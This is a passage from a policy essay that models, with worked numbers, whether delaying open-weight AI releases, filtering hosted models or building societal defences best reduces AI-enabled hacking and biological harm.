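| h₁ | Monthly harm through the hosted service | 10 | 10 |
| e | Share of that harm the filters block | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| d | Displacement: share of blocked misusers who get the same help elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.9 |
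| T | Number of months counted | 24 | 24 |
| h₂ | Monthly harm through the new model once its weights are public | 30 | 30 |
| m | Share of that harm that other sources do not already allow | 1 | 0.2 |
| L | Months of delay | 5 | 5 |
| a | Share of later harm prevented by defences built during the delay | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In case one, nobody can yet download a model with this skill. The filters block 8 of the 10 units of monthly harm, but half of the blocked misusers go elsewhere, so the filters prevent a net 4 units a month, or 96 units over 24 months.

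The delay prevents 30 units of harm a month for 5 months, or 150 units. For the remaining 19 months, the new defences prevent a tenth of the harm, or 3 units a month, which adds 57. Restriction therefore prevents 207 units, more than twice as much as remediation.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the new model would do three times as much harm as the service. The ratio could be that high because nobody monitors downloaded copies, but its true value is unknown. The five-month delay has some evidence behind it because it falls within the four to seven months by which open-weight models lag in hacking. But a developer's delay ends early if a rival publishes a similar model first.

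### When an equivalent model is already public

In case two, anyone can already download a model that is about as good. Nine in ten blocked misusers switch to it, so the filters prevent only 0.8 units of harm a month, or 19.2 over two years. 80% of the harm the new model could do is already possible with other sources, so delaying it prevents 41.4 units instead of 207.

Both measures lose four-fifths of their value. Restriction still averts about twice as much as remediation, but only because the two changes happen to be the same size. If m fell to 0.05 instead of 0.2, restriction would avert about 10 units, less than remediation would.

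Displacement depends on what the misuser wants to do, so a single value of d for "hacking" hides differences between tasks. Pogorelec reports that in Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 simulated attacks but completed only three. Misusers who lose access to a hosted model can therefore turn to GLM-5.3 without being refused, but those who need help with the other ten attacks may have no substitute.

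The value of m also depends on who would misuse the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates sophisticated attackers, who can steal weights or distil a hosted model, from opportunistic ones, who use whatever is easy to get. Suppose sophisticated attackers would do 80% of the harm with a new model, but could already do 90% of that harm without it. Opportunistic attackers would do the other 20%, but could do only 40% of that without it. Then m is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2, as in case two. Opportunistic attackers would do a fifth of the harm, but they account for 60% of the harm that a delay can prevent.

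### How long the delay must last

To find the delay at which the two measures break even, set restriction's benefit equal to remediation's and solve for L. In case one:

30 × [L + 0.1 × (24 − L)] = 96

This gives L = 0.9 months, or about 27 days. Case two gives the same answer because both benefits shrank by the same factor.

But 27 days is too short, because the formula treats *a* as fixed. Even with no delay, it would still add 72 units to the benefit of restriction for defences that nobody had time to build. Letting *a* grow with the delay is more realistic. If defenders add 0.02 to *a* each month, which brings it to 0.1 after five months, the break-even delay is 2.2 months. If they build nothing, it is 3.2 months.

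Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. With the inputs of case one, a delay that short would have averted less than the filters at any defender speed in this range.

### Subtracting the side effects

Legitimate users also lose some value because of filters. Suppose they lose 1 unit a month for two years and another 6 units when they move their software to a different model, for a total of 30 units. Would-be users of the new model lose 8 units a month if it is delayed for five months, for a total of 40.

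| | Remediation, after costs | Restriction, after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Case one | 66 | 167 |
| Case two, same costs | −10.8 | 1.4 |
| Case two, costs halved | 4.2 | 21.4 |

If the burden on legitimate users stays the same in case two, the filters do more harm than good and the delay's benefits barely match its harms. The burden would probably fall, though, because these users can also turn to the downloadable model. How far it falls depends on whether they can run it.

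Defenders may have more trouble than attackers finding a substitute. In Commey's model, the share of a group that still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which its members find one. His illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year of restriction, half of the defenders would lack a substitute, compared with 39% of the attackers.

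A restriction like this can hold back the people it is meant to protect, but it may still be worthwhile because it also holds back opportunistic attackers, who have few alternatives. Commey shows that if a hostile state already has an equivalent model, keeping a new one closed makes sense only when it prevents enough misuse by others and enough lasting losses to outweigh what defenders and other users give up.

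### Inputs that reverse the ranking

Remediation overtakes restriction in case one after fairly modest changes.

| Change to case one | Remediation | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| New model does 10 units of harm a month, not 30 | 96 | 69 |
| Hosted service does 25 units a month, not 10 | 240 | 207 |
| Other sources already allow 60% of the new model's harm | 96 | 82.8 |
| Delay lasts one month and defenders build nothing | 96 | 30 |
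| Count four years, and defenders build nothing | 192 | 150 |

Lower displacement alone would not be enough. Even if no blocked misuser found another source, remediation would avert 192 units, slightly less than 207.

The changes in the table could easily occur. A hosted model with millions of users and weak filters could do more harm than an open-weight model that few people can run. According to Commey, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, so most small criminal groups can't run it unless they rent the hardware. In such a case, the team should probably start with the hosted service.

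A more elaborate model doesn't make the ranking much more stable. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of inputs. Open weights with default safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for selected defenders followed by public release in 31.3%, permanent controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with few safeguards in 6.8%.

These percentages depend on the input ranges Commey chose, so, as he points out, they are not probabilities. Controlled access won 7.7% of the time when he narrowed the ranges and 32.3% when he widened them. Two analysts could therefore use the same equations and recommend opposite policies without either making a mistake.

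### What the calculation leaves out

**Measures affect each other.** Case one assumes that displacement stays at 50% for two years, but the delayed model comes out after five months, and blocked misusers can then switch to it. If displacement then rises to 90%, the filters avert 35.2 units instead of 96. Without the delay, displacement would be 90% from the start and the filters would avert only 19.2. The delay therefore adds 16 units to the value of the filters, which the formula for restriction leaves out. A team that can use both measures should assess them together.

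**Rare catastrophes can dominate an average.** Suppose the new model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each month of an attack that does 100,000 units of harm. That adds an average of 100 units a month, so a five-month delay averts another 500, more than everything else in case one. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the delay averts only another 5. Nobody can currently tell from the evidence which probability is closer to the truth. Users of Commey's model must also supply their own value for avoiding a catastrophe.

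**Harm rates are very uncertain.** The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 21* quotes an estimate that releasing Mythos as an open-weight model in February 2026 would have caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with a substantial chance of about $1 trillion. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits when it was released in August, and no damage on that scale has become public since. The estimate could still be right, because defenders had used the months in between to repair software and GLM-5.3 is weaker than Mythos Preview at other parts of hacking. Defensible values for h₂ could therefore differ by a factor of a hundred.

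Better records would narrow some of these gaps. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how much harm comes from people who could act only after a public release. These three correspond roughly to d, a and m.

### A third option

Both measures try to change who has a capability. Society can also prepare for many people having it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this adaptation and distinguish it from "capability-modifying" measures, which include both restriction and remediation. They divide the path to harm into five stages: the capability's development, its spread, its use, the initial damage and the wider consequences. Adaptation acts on the last three.

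Take a criminal who wants to use AI to shut down a hospital's computers:

- To **avoid** the attack, police can make it riskier by tracing and prosecuting hackers across borders.
- To **defend** against it, the hospital can repair its software and detect intruders early.
- To **remedy** the damage, it can keep backup systems, practise working without computers and restore its records quickly.

None of this depends on which model the criminal uses, so displacement does not weaken it. In case two, suppose people already do 30 units of harm a month with the downloadable model. Neither the filters nor the delay reduces that harm. Defences that take six months to build and then prevent a tenth of the harm would avert 54 units over two years, more than either of the other measures.

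Road safety is an encouraging precedent. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay that explains Bernardi and colleagues' framework, notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving helped. But cars had been common for decades by then, whereas AI capabilities spread in months.

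### The adaptation buffer

"Adaptation buffer" is Toner's term for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She opposes trying to prevent a capability's spread indefinitely, but supports limited delays that lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it, because people can start preparing before the capability exists.

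On this view, the value of a delay depends on how people use it, and the formula for restriction also shows this. Doubling the delay in case one from 5 to 10 months raises the harm averted from 207 to 342. Keeping the delay at 5 months but building defences that prevent 40% of later harm, instead of 10%, raises it to 378. A government that has won a five-month delay may therefore do better to work on defences than to seek five more months.

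Defences help only if people put them in place soon enough. Commey gives the probability that a defender with early access deploys protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

probability = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × τ))

Here μ is how quickly defenders deploy protection, λ is how quickly attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the delay in years. Suppose attackers need just over a year on average to find a substitute, and the delay is five months. If defenders need about five months on average to deploy protection, the probability is 55%. If they need two years, it falls to 16%.

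A longer delay helps slow defenders only up to a point. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, so even an unlimited delay would give the defenders only a one-in-nine chance of being ready first.

Thinking Machines considers preparation when it asks whether the ecosystem is ready for a release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) includes preparation in its threshold for unacceptable risk, which rises with society's ability to absorb the harm. The same model could therefore be below the threshold in one country and above it in another.

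### Hacking: fast repairs, slow installation

Adaptation suits hacking because fixing a flaw protects against every attacker, whichever model found it. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called on organisations to act against AI-assisted threats. They seem to see no better choice. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers that the agencies no longer believe anyone can limit powerful hacking capabilities to people with good intentions.

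Large software companies are fixing flaws much faster than before. Google released 3,686 security fixes for desktop Chrome between January and October 2026, compared with 270 in all of 2025, according to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026). Microsoft fixed 4,265 flaws that require users to install an update, up from 1,209. Volunteer projects have been much slower, as the backlog from Project Glasswing showed.

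So far, attacks have not grown in proportion to the number of known flaws. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of known flaws for the year passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. According to NDTV, the number of flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed hackers had used rose only from 245 in 2025 to 283 so far in 2026.

VulnCheck counts more exploited flaws, 1,363 out of about 100,000, but that is still only 1.4%. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in July VulnCheck had found a similar share, about 1%, among flaws discovered with AI. A VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was helping people find flaws more than it was helping them attack.

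That is good news for adaptation, but it may not last. Evidence of an attack often appears months after the attack itself, so the count for autumn 2026 is probably incomplete. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was already measurably changing how quickly vulnerabilities are exploited, as well as how quickly they are discovered.

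A fix also protects only the devices that install it, so a longer buffer does little for devices that don't receive fixes. NDTV reports that about 41% of web traffic from Windows computers in India came from Windows 10 in September. Microsoft now sends security fixes for Windows 10 only to users who enrol in an extended update programme, which costs nearly 6,000 rupees for the first year.

Hurried repairs also have drawbacks. In November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration within about a week. The causes were still unclear, but experts and US officials suspected rushed updates, according to CNA's *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech outages, experts say* (2026). One expert, Yuval Itzchakov of A Security, said companies install emergency fixes in core systems within hours, often without full testing. Bank of America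 brought in 1,000 contractors to repair flaws Mythos had found. A full comparison would subtract these drawbacks from the benefits of adaptation, just as it subtracts the harm of refusals from the benefits of filters.

Since few flaws lead to attacks, defenders can reduce both costs by fixing the most dangerous ones first. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks and ranks flaws found with AI and passes them to government and infrastructure defenders. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone fixed the flaws.

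### Biology: slow defences

If AI helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, doctors may need a new vaccine or drug, which factories then have to produce and health services have to distribute. Toner suggests preparing before any attack, with vaccines and antivirals that work against many viruses, stockpiles of protective equipment and better systems for detecting outbreaks. She offers these as examples, not expert recommendations, but all of them would take much longer than updating a browser to fix a security flaw.

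Governments can act sooner on the materials and equipment that a biological attacker also needs. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan propose screening DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in the controls by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. Screening could begin long before a new vaccine was ready, and it works whether the customer learned the method from an AI model or a textbook.

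| | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Main defence | Repairing flaws | Screening orders, vaccines, protective equipment |
| Time to put it in place | Hours to months, longer for neglected systems | Possibly months for screening, often years for the rest |
| What an attacker needs besides a model | Often only a computer and a target | Materials, equipment and practical skill |
| Learning from small attacks | Frequent | Rare |

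More of the buffer for biology may also have passed than it seems. Toner wrote in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, since OpenAI had said its models were close to giving them meaningful help. Nobody has measured the lag in biology as well as the lag in hacking, so it isn't clear how much of the buffer is left.

In hacking, a delay of a few months can be enough to repair the most exposed systems, if their owners act. In biology, the same delay might be enough to extend screening but not to develop and stockpile a vaccine. A longer restriction is more useful in biology, and it may also be easier to achieve, because filtering a model's training data works better for biology than for hacking.

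### Harms that may outrun any defence

Adaptation assumes that a defence exists and that people can build it in time. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this is always true. Some capabilities may favour the attacker so heavily that even a better model cannot defend against them. A very capable protein model, for example, might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They think governments may have to limit the spread of such capabilities and should prepare the means to do so.

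Bernardi and colleagues also note that societies usually adapt by noticing harm, responding and checking whether the response worked, but some damage may be permanent before that cycle is complete. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. There would not be decades to respond to a pandemic, and no later response could remedy the main harm of an attack that kills a large number of people.

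Toner accepts much of this. She warns that the buffer may be too short or the defences too hard to build, and that someone could suddenly find a way to make already public models much better at hacking. She still prefers adaptation to trying to control the capability permanently, because she thinks control would fail as the capability became cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a country relying on control alone would suffer more when that control failed, because it would have built no other defences.

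Their argument is persuasive against relying only on restriction, but it does not show that restriction is useless where defence is weakest. If nobody can build a defence, *a* is zero and a delay prevents harm only while it lasts. For an attack that could kill millions, even a temporary delay may justify major sacrifices. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which supports preparing society for capable open-weight models, says that preparation must "reinforce, not replace" efforts to govern them. In biology, this could mean withholding the weights of a model that clearly helps novices make a pathogen, while extending DNA screening to more suppliers.
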